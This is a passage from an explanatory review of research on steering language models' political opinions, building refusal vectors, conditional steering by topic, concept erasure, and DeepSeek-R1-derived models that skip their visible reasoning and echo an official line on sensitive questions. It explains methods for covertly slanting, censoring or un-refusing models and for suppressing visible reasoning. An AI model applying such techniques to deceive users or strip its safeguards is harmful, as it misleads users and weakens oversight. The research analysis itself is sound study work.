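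Independent evidence suggests that models share political opinions across at least some languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found that politically aligning multilingual models shifted their opinions almost uniformly across five Western languages. Alignment usually means further training, which can adjust the whole model, so its effects may spread more evenly than those of a vector added to a quarter of the heads. But a representation of politics shared across languages would help both methods.

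The political direction may be less widely shared outside Western languages. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) that each language encodes ideology along a somewhat different direction, so a steering vector has to be converted before it will work in another language. Suppose hidden states had two entries, and the left-right axis were (1, 0) for English text but (0, 1) for Urdu. Adding the English vector to an Urdu hidden state would not change its position on the Urdu axis. Rotating the Urdu states by 90 degrees would align the two axes, and the same vector would then work for both languages.

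The researchers mapped each language's hidden states onto the English ones with an orthogonal transformation, which can rotate or reflect the space but preserves all distances and angles. They then steered the model in every language with a single vector averaged over the languages, and compared this with using a separate vector for each language. Both methods were fairly stable in Western languages, but in Asian languages the separate vectors became much less effective, while the aligned vector weakened less.

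This is compatible with the results of Gurgurov and colleagues, whose unaligned vectors worked in four languages, all written in the Latin alphabet and all European except Turkish. Their experiment included no language like Urdu or Amharic, where alignment would matter most. The experiment also doesn't show that alignment was unnecessary in Turkish, where a poorly matched direction might be one reason the liberal push spoiled so many answers.

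### The same direction in other tasks

A political vector learned from statements might affect only how a model writes statements. Zhang tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, Zhang derived steering vectors from lawmakers' voting scores, using Kim and colleagues' procedure. The steered models then judged texts for bias, predicted votes and rewrote statements in neutral language.

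For the first task, Zhang had GPT-4o-mini write 240 one-sentence policy statements in the names of 40 members of Congress, on abortion, immigration, border control and aid to Ukraine, Israel and Gaza. The steered model then classified each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama 2 judged the statements relative to its new position, calling most of them conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right.

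Zhang measured the effect as a correlation between the steering strength and the average label. A negative value means that the model, when pushed one way, sees more bias on the opposite side. (The label values printed in the paper would give this pattern a positive sign, so Zhang presumably reversed one of the scales.)

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
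| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Llama 3.1 mostly labelled more texts liberal when steered left, the opposite of the other two models. Each correlation is based on only seven steering strengths, so a value has to exceed about 0.75 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The changes of sign within a single model, such as Qwen's at 16 heads, could therefore be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between Llama 3.1 and the other models, because all the large correlations are positive for Llama 3.1 and negative for the others. The correlations are computed from averages, so they measure how steadily the labels moved, not how far.

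Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 treats holding a position and perceiving it in others as the same thing. Steering along a liberal direction can plausibly affect how a model labels the politics of a text in two opposing ways. It can shift the standpoint from which the model judges, so that moderate texts are labeled conservative, and it can also make the model more likely to output the word "liberal". The balance between these effects may differ from model to model, in which case only testing would show whether steering makes the labels more liberal or more conservative.

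The result matters because people use language models to sort and moderate text as well as to write it. Zhang warns that an ideological lean could make moderation stricter on one side's views. A steered moderation system might output only a list of posts it has marked as biased, without writing any political text.

Vote predictions were much harder to shift. Zhang used 40 differently worded prompts to ask each model whether a liberal or a conservative would more likely vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang kept the steering strength within ±20 because ±30 often made the answers unreadable. All three models overwhelmingly chose Biden for the liberal voter at every strength. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1 shifted in the expected direction and Qwen hardly shifted. Llama 2 shifted in the opposite direction, predicting Biden more often when steered to the right.

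Zhang infers that models represent voting along a different dimension from political talk, or that training on human feedback has made them harder to manipulate on elections. But the prompt had already stated the voter's politics, and a model can correctly answer that a liberal would probably vote for Biden in that contest, whatever its own lean. The figure was also already near its maximum, so a leftward push could hardly raise it. Llama 2's backward shift is harder to explain this way, and fits better with the idea that the lawmaker direction mixes several things.

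The last task is the most relevant to covert slant. Zhang prompted Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements so that they were politically neutral, and had GPT-5 grade the results. The rewrites became more liberal when the model was steered left and more conservative when it was steered right. One original statement, on transgender rights, was that schools should respect students' privacy while keeping everyone safe. Without steering, the model wrote of balancing privacy against an inclusive environment. When steered left, it added a struggle for justice in the face of "systemic oppression". A user who had asked for neutral wording would have received slanted wording labelled as neutral, although the label came from Zhang's prompt, not the model.

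Pushes to the left and right had unequal effects. Zhang reports that leftward pushes changed the bias judgments less than rightward ones did, and that in the rewriting task leftward pushes gave fluent text while rightward ones often damaged it. The rightward version of the transgender-rights statement, for example, trails off incoherently. Zhang attributes the imbalance to the models' training. That may be true of Llama 2, but conservative pushes don't always do more damage, since in Llama 3.1 the liberal push ruined the Turkish answers.

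### Left and right as several concepts

Political steering transfers unevenly partly because "left" and "right" each cover several positions that don't always go together. Hu and colleagues cite the Political Compass website's example of France's National Front (now the National Rally), which people commonly call far right although it has supported left-leaning economic policies.

A single left-right axis can give a party that combines redistribution with nationalism the same score as a party with no strong views on anything. If economic views are on one axis and views about the nation on another, with −1 for left and 1 for right, a direction learned from parties that are consistently left or right on both will be about (0.71, 0.71). A party at (−1, 1) then has a projection of −0.71 + 0.71 = 0, the same as a party at (0, 0). Steering along this direction also moves both positions left or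 right together, so no strength will take a model from the centre to nationalism combined with redistribution. That would require a separate vector for each axis.

This is why Hu and colleagues use four dimensions, which they define as follows:

| Dimension | Left concept | Right concept | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
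| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

In layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the hidden states of pro-market statements, which count as right-wing, overlapped with those of pro-liberty statements, which count as left-wing. The overlap appears in a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so the groups may be further apart in the full space. Still, arguments for free markets and for civil liberties plausibly share vocabulary about freedom. A vector built from a mix of such statements would partly cancel itself out.

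The four dimensions leave some ambiguity. The scheme puts guns under a heading where the left stands for liberty and the right for authority, but in the United States the people who defend gun ownership as a liberty are usually conservatives. A vector for "liberty" could therefore push a model toward the left on abortion and toward the right on guns. Anyone who builds a political vector has to decide how to classify such issues, and different decisions will produce vectors with different effects.

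The problem is greater when a direction derived from one country's politics is applied to another's. American voting scores can summarize politics with one number because the two parties in Congress disagree along similar lines on most issues. Zhang leaves open whether comparable directions exist, and generalize, in countries whose parties divide differently. Results in other languages don't answer this question. Nadeem and colleagues cover 50 countries but report only one steering result per language, so the United States, Britain, Nigeria and Uganda share a single result for English. A vector can move French-language answers along the Political Compass without matching any division between parties in France or Ivory Coast.

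### Why a vector can work on average and fail on a prompt

Even within one language and task, a steering vector with a clear average effect can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. On Tam's Obamacare prompt, for example, steering in either direction produced a warning against repeal.

For a small push, the change in the log-odds of a conservative answer over a liberal one on prompt i is approximately

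α (g(i) · v)

where g(i) is the direction in which the hidden state would have to move to make the conservative answer to that prompt more likely. The steering vector v is the same for every prompt, but g(i) isn't, because the model reaches its answers about taxes and about abortion by different routes. If g(i) makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with v, the product is negative and the prompt responds backwards.

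Suppose g(i) · v is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The vector then works on average, but about 31% of prompts move the wrong way. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share falls to 16%. Raising α doesn't reduce the share, because it multiplies the good and bad effects equally, though the formula no longer holds at high strengths.

The geometry of the training examples partly predicts how well a steering vector holds up. A vector built from contrasting pairs is the average of the differences in activations within each pair, and it represents those differences well only if they point in similar directions. Similarity of direction can be measured by the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. When there are many differences, all of length 1, the average cosine between the vector and a single difference is roughly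 the square root of the average cosine between two differences. An average cosine of 0.6 between differences therefore gives about 0.77 between the vector and each difference, while an average of 0.1 gives only 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. In the second case, the vector can be a poor guide to any particular example even if it was built from hundreds of them.

It also matters how far apart the two groups of hidden states lie along the vector, compared with the spread within each group. If they overlap heavily, the direction mostly captures something other than politics. Nadeem and colleagues measured this separation in Mistral 7B for five European languages and found it clearest in German and French and weakest in English. They say steering tends to be more stable in languages with higher separation. If so, English is an awkward reference language for their method, which maps every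 other language onto it.

These considerations favour vectors built from pairs on a single issue. Pairs about taxation will be more consistent with one another than pairs drawn from all of politics, so the resulting vector should be more reliable on tax questions but less useful elsewhere. Steering a model on one issue would therefore be easier than making it conservative about everything.

### Longer conversations and larger models

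Almost all the evidence comes from short replies to single prompts. Gurgurov and colleagues limited the steered model's replies to 100 tokens, and Nadeem and colleagues asked for two or three sentences. Zhang lists long and interactive exchanges as still to be tested. People often talk to a chatbot for much longer, and steering may work differently there because each new hidden state depends on everything said before.

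A steering direction may represent something different in a long conversation. In a vector learned from isolated statements, "conservative" may be a property of the sentence the model has just read. Twenty messages into an argument, the hidden states may also need to represent which views belong to the user, which belong to a politician under discussion and which the model has defended so far. Adding the same vector might then strengthen the model's own conservative claims, or make it attribute conservative views to the user. An early slanted answer also stays in the conversation and influences later ones, so the slant could build up even at a constant steering strength. An experimenter could test whether the vector's effect changes by measuring it at the first, tenth and thirtieth replies.

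The range of model sizes is just as narrow. Kim, Tam, Gurgurov, Zhang, Nadeem and their colleagues all steered models with between 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Zhang gives limited computing power and the lack of efficient software for steering many prompts at once as reasons, and says that transfer to larger models has been little studied. Adding a vector involves the same arithmetic at any size, and a company that runs a large model already has the hardware, but it is uncertain whether a single vector would have a similar effect.

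Unsteered models give some reason for caution. As Gurgurov and colleagues moved from smaller to larger models, the number of language pairs with significantly different politics generally rose:

| Model family | Social axis, smaller model | Social axis, larger model | Economic axis, smaller model | Economic axis, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 19 | 31 | 2 | 25 |
| Aya Expanse (8B and 32B) | 28 | 53 | 36 | 44 |
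| Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) | 16 | 43 | 13 | 33 |

The researchers take this as a sign that larger models form more finely differentiated political representations in each language. If so, a vector learned from English may carry over less well in a large model than it did in Llama 3.1 8B. Another possible reason for the rise in Llama 3.1 is that the 70B model gave fewer unusable answers than the 8B model in every language, which may have made its scores less noisy and real differences easier to detect. That can't be the general explanation, because the larger Aya Expanse model gave more unusable answers than the smaller one in 12 of the 14 languages.

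### Steering to reduce bias

Several of these researchers want to use steering to remove a political lean. Gurgurov and colleagues say that people should use their method only for research and reducing bias, and that user-facing products should disclose it. Nadeem and colleagues designed their method to remove political lean and tested it on Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

Their procedure varies the force of the push from one token to the next. It computes the model's uncertainty u, which is 0 when one next token is certain and 1 when all the candidates are equally likely, and sets the strength to

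γ = γ(max) × (1 − u)

With four candidate tokens at probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, u is about 0.12 and the push has 88% of its full force. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, u is about 0.92 and the push falls to 8%. This is meant to correct confident, one-sided statements and leave balanced ones alone. But a model can be confident because a statement is true, and many of the most predictable tokens are grammatical words with no political content. The researchers acknowledge that confidence may not track ideological certainty.

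The printed equations define the steering vector as the neutral state minus the biased one and then subtract it, which would push the model away from neutrality. This contradicts the text, so it is probably a misprint, but anyone repeating the work would need to check the sign.

The scores run from −10 to 10, with negative values for left-wing or libertarian answers. These are some of the averages before and after steering:

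| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

Before steering, 14 of the 32 languages in the table had averages statistically distinguishable from zero, and 7 did afterwards. Automatic measures of length, coherence and vocabulary showed little loss of quality, but no human readers checked the texts.

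The results are surprisingly uniform. In all 32 languages, the average after steering is between 31% and 44% of the average before, with the same sign, even in Spanish, where the starting value is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the same vector everywhere should move every language in the same direction, so if it brought Portuguese closer to zero, it would take Zulu further away. A general softening of the answers, such as from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", could shrink both averages, but that would be a change in tone more than in politics. Softening would also narrow the statistical margins in the same proportion as the averages, but the margins narrowed less, to between half and two-thirds of their former width. Another group should replicate these figures before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

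The design also makes a positive result more likely, because the researchers derived their contrasting pairs from the Political Compass propositions and then measured bias with the same test. Steering may have moderated the model's answers to the quiz without changing how it writes about politics. To get a strong contrast, the researchers kept only pairs of sentences with very little similarity in meaning, whereas Wehner and colleagues recommend closely matched pairs. The vector may therefore reflect much besides ideology.

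If the method works as described, its supporters have a reasonable case. Nobody decided that a model should be left-wing in Portuguese and right-wing in Zulu, and users of either language have no way to know that they are getting different politics. Steering could reduce these unintended differences at any time, without retraining, in open models that many organizations use.

The objection is that a correction needs a target, and choosing the target is a political act. Nadeem and colleagues count a score of zero as neutral, but zero on the Political Compass depends on which propositions its creators wrote and how they weighted them. A model can score zero by giving moderate answers to every question, or by giving far-left answers to half and far-right answers to the rest. Using English as the reference language is another assumption, and the researchers concede that it may leave an English-centred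 bias in place.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that models lean left partly because their training texts contain academic or expert consensus, which agrees with progressive positions on some social and political questions. If so, pulling every answer toward the middle would make the model less accurate on those questions. On a question of values, such as how much inequality a society should accept, there is no expert answer, so the case for a balanced reply is stronger. A single vector applied to every prompt steers the answers to both kinds of question.

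Zhang found that steering changes how a model judges other people's texts as well as how it writes, and warns that reducing bias in one task may introduce it in another. For example, steering a left-leaning model toward the centre might cause it to flag liberal posts as biased more often.

Consistency, meaning the same answer to the same question in every language, is the goal that requires the fewest political judgments, since no one has to locate the centre of politics. But it assumes that users in Istanbul and London should get the same answer, and someone still has to decide what that answer is. Moving a model from −1.10 to zero is the same operation as moving it from zero to 1.10, and an operator could describe either result as balanced by choosing a suitable baseline.

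## Can the same tools make a model avoid a topic or lose a concept?

Steering can make a model refuse political questions, but a single vector strong enough to block nearly all of them also blocks most ordinary requests. An operator can limit this damage by adding the vector only when a prompt matches a chosen topic. Concept erasure, by contrast, is a poor way to make a model avoid a topic. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) erased the concept of politics from two chat models, and both then refused political prompts less often.

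### Refusal, deflection, an official line and a lost concept

A model can fail to answer a political question in at least four ways. Take a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989:

| Outcome | What the user might see | Is the information still in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss this topic" | Usually |
| Deflection | A description of the square's architecture | Usually |
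| Official line | A statement that the government restored order | Usually |
| Lost concept | A vague or mistaken answer | No, or not in usable form |

Asking in another language can show that a model still has information it refuses to give. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked GLM-Z1, a Chinese open model, 32 questions in English on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and it gave detailed, accurate answers to all of them. When asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

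Frank also had people label 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. An answer could receive several labels.

| Model | Accurate | Official line | Evasion | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

These habits come from training. Half of the answers came from control runs in which Frank removed an unrelated direction, and those runs produced exactly as many official-line answers as the unmodified models did. Two reviewers agreed well on which answers refused or repeated an official line but much less on which evaded the question, so the evasion column is the least reliable.

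Only GLM-4 refused anything, and it was also by far the most accurate, so ranking these models by how rarely they refuse would almost reverse their order of accuracy. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found a similar gap between languages in a group of Chinese models, which deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Yadav and colleagues call politically motivated refusals "hard" censorship and selective framing "soft" censorship, and they measured only the hard kind.

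Developers may be moving from models that refuse to answer to models that answer with the official framing. On 16 Chinese prompts, Frank found that Qwen2.5-7B refused one, its successor Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none. Over the same releases, an automated judge's average score for official framing rose from 4.33 to 5.00 on a five-point scale. The sample is very small, and the judge also tagged two of the Qwen3.5 answers as resembling refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the same shift in models that interpret images.

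### Building a vector for refusal

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) built a steering vector that runs from compliance to refusal. They weighted each prompt according to the model's behaviour, whereas Panickssery and colleagues gave every contrasting pair equal weight.

For each prompt x, they sampled several openings of the model's reply and computed a refusal score:

R(x) = Σ p(s) f(s)

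Here p(s) is the probability of the opening s. The function f(s) is 1 if the opening contains refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", −1 if it complies, and 0 if it is unclear. If 70% of the probability goes to refusals, 20% to compliance and 10% to unclear openings, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The researchers used the scores to sort about 1,000 prompts into a refused group, an answered group and a grey zone between them. They took the average hidden state of the grey zone, h₀, as a neutral point and computed a weighted average for the refused group:

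r = Σ R(x)(h(x) − h₀) / Σ R(x)

The hidden state h(x) comes from the last token of the prompt. In the refusal average, a prompt with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.3, so clear refusals shape the vector more than doubtful ones. The researchers calculated a compliance average the same way from the answered group, scaled both averages to length 1, and subtracted the compliance average from the refusal average to get the refusal–compliance vector.

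They also changed how the vector is applied. With v scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h' = h − (v·(h − h₀))v + αkv

The middle term removes any refusal or compliance signal already in the hidden state, and the last term sets a new level. The constant k is the projection of a typical full refusal, so α runs from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal. Suppose k is 10 and two prompts have projections of 2 and 7. Adding 3, as ordinary steering might, would move them to 5 and 10, but this method moves both to 10 at α = 1 and to 0 at α = 0. With α near 0, the models refused harmful requests about half the time, as expected if the signal had been removed.

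Cyberey and Evans tested the vector on 300 harmless instructions in eight models with between 1.8 and 8 billion parameters. Before steering, the average probability of refusal was between 0.01 and 0.03. At α = 1, it rose to between 0.93 and 1.00 in six models, 0.69 in Yi-1.5-6B and 0.47 in Llama 2 7B.

The vector can therefore make most of these models refuse requests, but the refusals aren't limited to one topic. The researchers learned it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and at full strength it blocks a request for a recipe as readily as a question about an election. Such vectors reduce refusals when applied with a negative strength, which can restore answers on censored topics but can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

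### Answers that skip the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually in a marked section that some services show to the user. Cyberey and Evans studied three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, meaning they were trained to imitate its outputs.

On some prompts, these models closed the reasoning section as soon as it had opened, leaving it blank, and went straight to a final answer. The researchers call this "thought suppression". They compared 500 harmless prompts with 1,455 prompts on subjects thought to be objectionable to the Chinese Communist Party:

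| Model size | Harmless: skipped reasoning | Sensitive: skipped reasoning | Sensitive: refused | Sensitive: skipped without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 75.3% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 74.8% | 43.6% | 33.2% |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows how often the model skipped its visible reasoning but still answered, which it did in a third or more of cases. These answers often followed the government's position, particularly on questions about China's sovereignty. When prompts concerned historical events or criticism of leaders, the model more often skipped its reasoning and also refused outright.

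The models skipped their reasoning on only 2% to 5% of harmful requests and refused them less often than the politically sensitive prompts, so caution about danger can't explain the pattern.

The suppression came from training. Cyberey and Evans suspect that DeepSeek introduced it as a form of censorship, though the evidence doesn't establish intent. DeepSeek says in its usage notes that the models sometimes skip their reasoning, and recommends a way to force them to reason. The distilled models may also have learned to skip reasoning from the short, standard replies the larger model gave to sensitive questions.

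An operator could strengthen the model's tendency to skip its reasoning, whatever the origin of that tendency. Whether the model skips depends on the first token after the reasoning section opens. One kind of line break leads to an immediate close, and another leads to normal reasoning. The researchers subtracted the probability of the second from that of the first and used the result in place of the refusal score when weighting the hidden states. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pushing along the resulting vector made skipping more likely, and pushing against it made reasoning more likely. They measured this effect on the probabilities of the two line breaks, so it is unproven that adding suppression would also make the answers more official in tone.

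### How precisely can one vector block politics?

Most of the political steering experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), from the company Multiverse Computing, used Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model that has 80 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

They found that searching for standard phrases missed many of this model's refusals. Asked about public debate in China, for example, it might describe a vibrant public discourse guided by socialist values. The researchers therefore had a second model judge five sampled answers to each prompt as refusals or non-refusals, and counted deflections and state-aligned answers as refusals. They then computed the steering vector as

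v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where d is the difference between the average hidden states of refused and answered prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the answered ones, which records how much the entries vary and which vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives more weight to entries in which the two groups differ reliably. In the earlier example, where two groups differ by the same amount on a steady entry and a variable one, it gives the steady entry about 25 times the weight of the other.

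The researchers learned the vector from 1,497 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government and a larger set that included mathematics, programming and conversation. They then used it to push the model toward refusal, and tested the model on 100 general prompts and on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing.

Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political prompts. Mild steering raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on the general prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72% and modestly increased refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most of the general prompts and became largely unusable.

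Overlap between the two groups of prompts would produce this pattern. Suppose each prompt has a level of refusal signal, normally distributed within its group with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses when the level passes a threshold. If the political average starts 0.67 below the threshold, the model refuses 25% of political prompts. If the general average starts 2.5 below it, an assumption made only for illustration, a vector that raises every prompt equally gives these results:

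| Push | Political prompts refused | General prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 3% |
| 1.26 | 72% | 11% |
| 3.0 | 99% | 69% |

A small push moves many political prompts past the threshold because they already lie near it. But a push large enough to move the most innocuous political question past the threshold also moves most other prompts past it. A better vector would separate political prompts further from the rest, but some overlap is likely to remain because some questions, such as one about hospital waiting times, are partly political and partly medical.

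The vector is also imprecise within politics. It came from Chinese subjects but also increased refusals on British and European ones. This imprecision suits an operator who wants a customer-service assistant to avoid politics altogether, a reasonable aim that the operator can state openly. The vector is much less useful to someone who wants to hide a single scandal and leave other political answers intact.

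The judge counted several kinds of non-answer together, so the figures of 50% and 72% don't show how often the steered model openly declined and how often it deflected. García-Ferrero and colleagues say that suitable training examples could target one kind. The distinction matters for covert tuning because a user can see a plain refusal but may not notice an omission.

### Steering only when the topic comes up

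García-Ferrero and colleagues note that a robust system would need carefully chosen data or a gate that turns the steering on and off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues had already built such a gate in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their method, conditional steering, uses one vector to recognize a kind of prompt and a second to change the answer.

The condition vector c points toward hidden states produced by prompts on the chosen subject, and the behaviour vector v points toward refusal. In its simplest form, the rule is

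h' = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and h' = h otherwise.

The threshold θ sets how closely the hidden state must line up with c to trigger the push. If c = (0.6, 0.8) stands for prompts about elections and θ is 0.6, a hidden state of (3, 1) triggers the push because its cosine with c is 0.82. A hidden state of (3, −1) has a cosine of only 0.32, so it passes through unchanged. Once triggered, the push continues for the rest of the answer.

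The researchers found the refusal vector by attaching phrases such as "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure! Let me" to the same instructions and comparing the hidden states at those phrases. For the condition vector, they compared whole prompts from inside and outside the chosen category. An automatic search then chose the similarity threshold, the layer at which to check it, and whether to steer above or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

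The main experiment made models refuse harmful prompts, with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts held back for testing:

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without a gate, a stronger push causes more mistaken refusals. A gate makes errors depend mainly on how well the model recognizes the topic, so the operator can increase the push until the text starts to degrade. In the illustration above, the strongest push blocks 99% of political prompts and 69% of general ones. If a gate recognized 95% of political prompts and wrongly opened for 2% of general ones, the same push would block about 95% of political prompts and 2% of general ones.

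Lee and colleagues tested no political category, so the accuracy of a political gate is unknown. Their categories included hate speech, legal opinions, health advice and crime planning. When they limited a model to one category and had it refuse everything else, the method worked better for categories whose language differed more from the rest. Hate speech, for example, was easier to isolate than legal opinion. "Politics" would probably be difficult to isolate because it shares its vocabulary with economics, health and history. A particular massacre, politician or court case should be easier because it has distinctive names and dates. Conditional steering may therefore work best on narrow topics like these, which ungated vectors handle worst.

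An operator can also combine conditions, for instance to refuse prompts about either of two subjects. The second vector doesn't have to produce refusals. Lee and colleagues point out that conditions can control most kinds of steering, so an operator could apply a conservative or liberal vector only to questions about one election.

Later methods refine the gate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes three of them. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with the prompt, SafeSwitch uses a trained probe as the gate, and AlphaSteer learns a push designed to vanish on harmless prompts. ALTSTEER's own method steers the model first toward refusal and then toward a constructive alternative, so the user gets some help with a related, acceptable request. The method is meant for safety, but on a political topic the same smooth change of subject would deflect the user's question.

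### What concept erasure guarantees

Steering toward refusal changes how the model responds to a topic but leaves its representation of the topic in place. Concept erasure tries to remove the representation. The best-known method, *LEACE* (2023), mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited hidden state better than it could by always giving the same answer.

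The guarantee depends on averages. Suppose the concept divides texts into two groups, such as Republican and Democratic tweets. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for that group's average hidden state, so if both groups have the same average hidden state, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. Individual scores still vary, but under the usual training penalties the classifier can't do better than giving every text the same score.

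Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the hidden states least. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h' = h − (a·(h − m))d

where m is the overall average and d is the difference between the group averages. The list a measures how far a hidden state lies toward one group, taking into account how much each entry normally varies, and its scale makes a·d equal to 1.

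In the earlier example, the parties differ by 1 on each of two entries, and the first entry varies little within each party while the second varies a lot. Here a is about (0.96, 0.04), because the first entry is the more reliable guide to party. If the Republican average is (0.5, 0.5), its a·h is 0.5, so the method subtracts 0.5 × (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). The Democratic average, (−0.5, −0.5), also moves to (0, 0). Removing only a probe's direction, as Tam did, would not make the averages equal in this example.

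To erase a concept throughout a model, LEACE edits the layers in order from first to last. It fits each edit to hidden states that already reflect the earlier edits, because each edit changes what later layers compute. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had no measurable effect, so the model evidently relied on the part-of-speech information.

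The guarantee has gaps that matter for politics. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can have the same average for two groups and still help tell them apart. Suppose every Democratic tweet scores 0, while three-quarters of Republican tweets score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, yet a random Republican tweet outranks a random Democratic one 75% of the time. Erasure can therefore be perfect in the LEACE sense even when the AUC, the measure Tam used, is 0.75.

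Information can also remain within subgroups. Suppose Republican tweets score 1 point higher than Democratic ones when the subject is taxes and 1 point lower when it is guns. The average difference across an even mix of the two subjects is zero, but a classifier restricted to tax tweets can still detect the difference between the parties.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are also non-linear. If one group's scores were all 0 and the other's were evenly split between −1 and 1, the averages would match, but a classifier that ignored the sign would separate the groups perfectly. The LEACE paper conjectures that no edit can block every non-linear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) attempts non-linear erasure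 and checks it by training new classifiers on the edited hidden states, some to predict the erased attribute and others to predict the information that should survive. Its test attributes were gender and race, not politics.

A probe's success on its own training prompts can't show that a concept has survived, so such a check needs prompts held back from training. With 48 prompts and 4,096 entries per hidden state, Frank's probes separated political from non-political prompts perfectly, but they fit randomly shuffled labels just as well. On held-back prompts, the probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

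### Why erasing a concept doesn't delete knowledge

Even perfect erasure of a concept would leave most of the related facts in the model. For a two-group concept such as "political or not", LEACE removes at most one direction from a space that may have thousands of dimensions. This removes the label, but the date of a protest, the city where it happened and the names of the people involved are separate information that the model can retrieve using the words of the prompt.

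The edit also leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept returns when the operator stops applying the edit. Unlearning methods instead try to change the weights so that the model can no longer produce certain information. To test unlearning convincingly, researchers would have to rephrase questions about that information, ask them in other languages and check whether a little further training brings the answers back.

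Yadav and colleagues tested most directly whether the concept of politics can be erased. They fitted LEACE to 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about other taboo subjects, then measured refusals on 3,600 political prompts built from censored tweets and from questions sensitive in China. After the erasure, the refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% for OLMo 7B.

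This may be because the models had learned to refuse prompts with political content, and without that cue they responded to the rest of the prompt. Erasing the concept of politics to stop a model from discussing it would have the opposite effect.

The drop may overstate how many useful answers the erasure produced, because the researchers' refusal rate leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical replies. In another of their tests, 87% of Llama's replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the reported refusal rate of 26.7% came from the remaining 13%. A model that erasure had partly broken could therefore show a lower refusal rate without answering more questions. Erasure broke LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, so that it failed on every prompt. A second screening model, PromptGuard, hardly changed. A comparison with random erasure, like the one in the LEACE experiments, would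 help show how much of the drop came from losing a political cue and how much from general damage.

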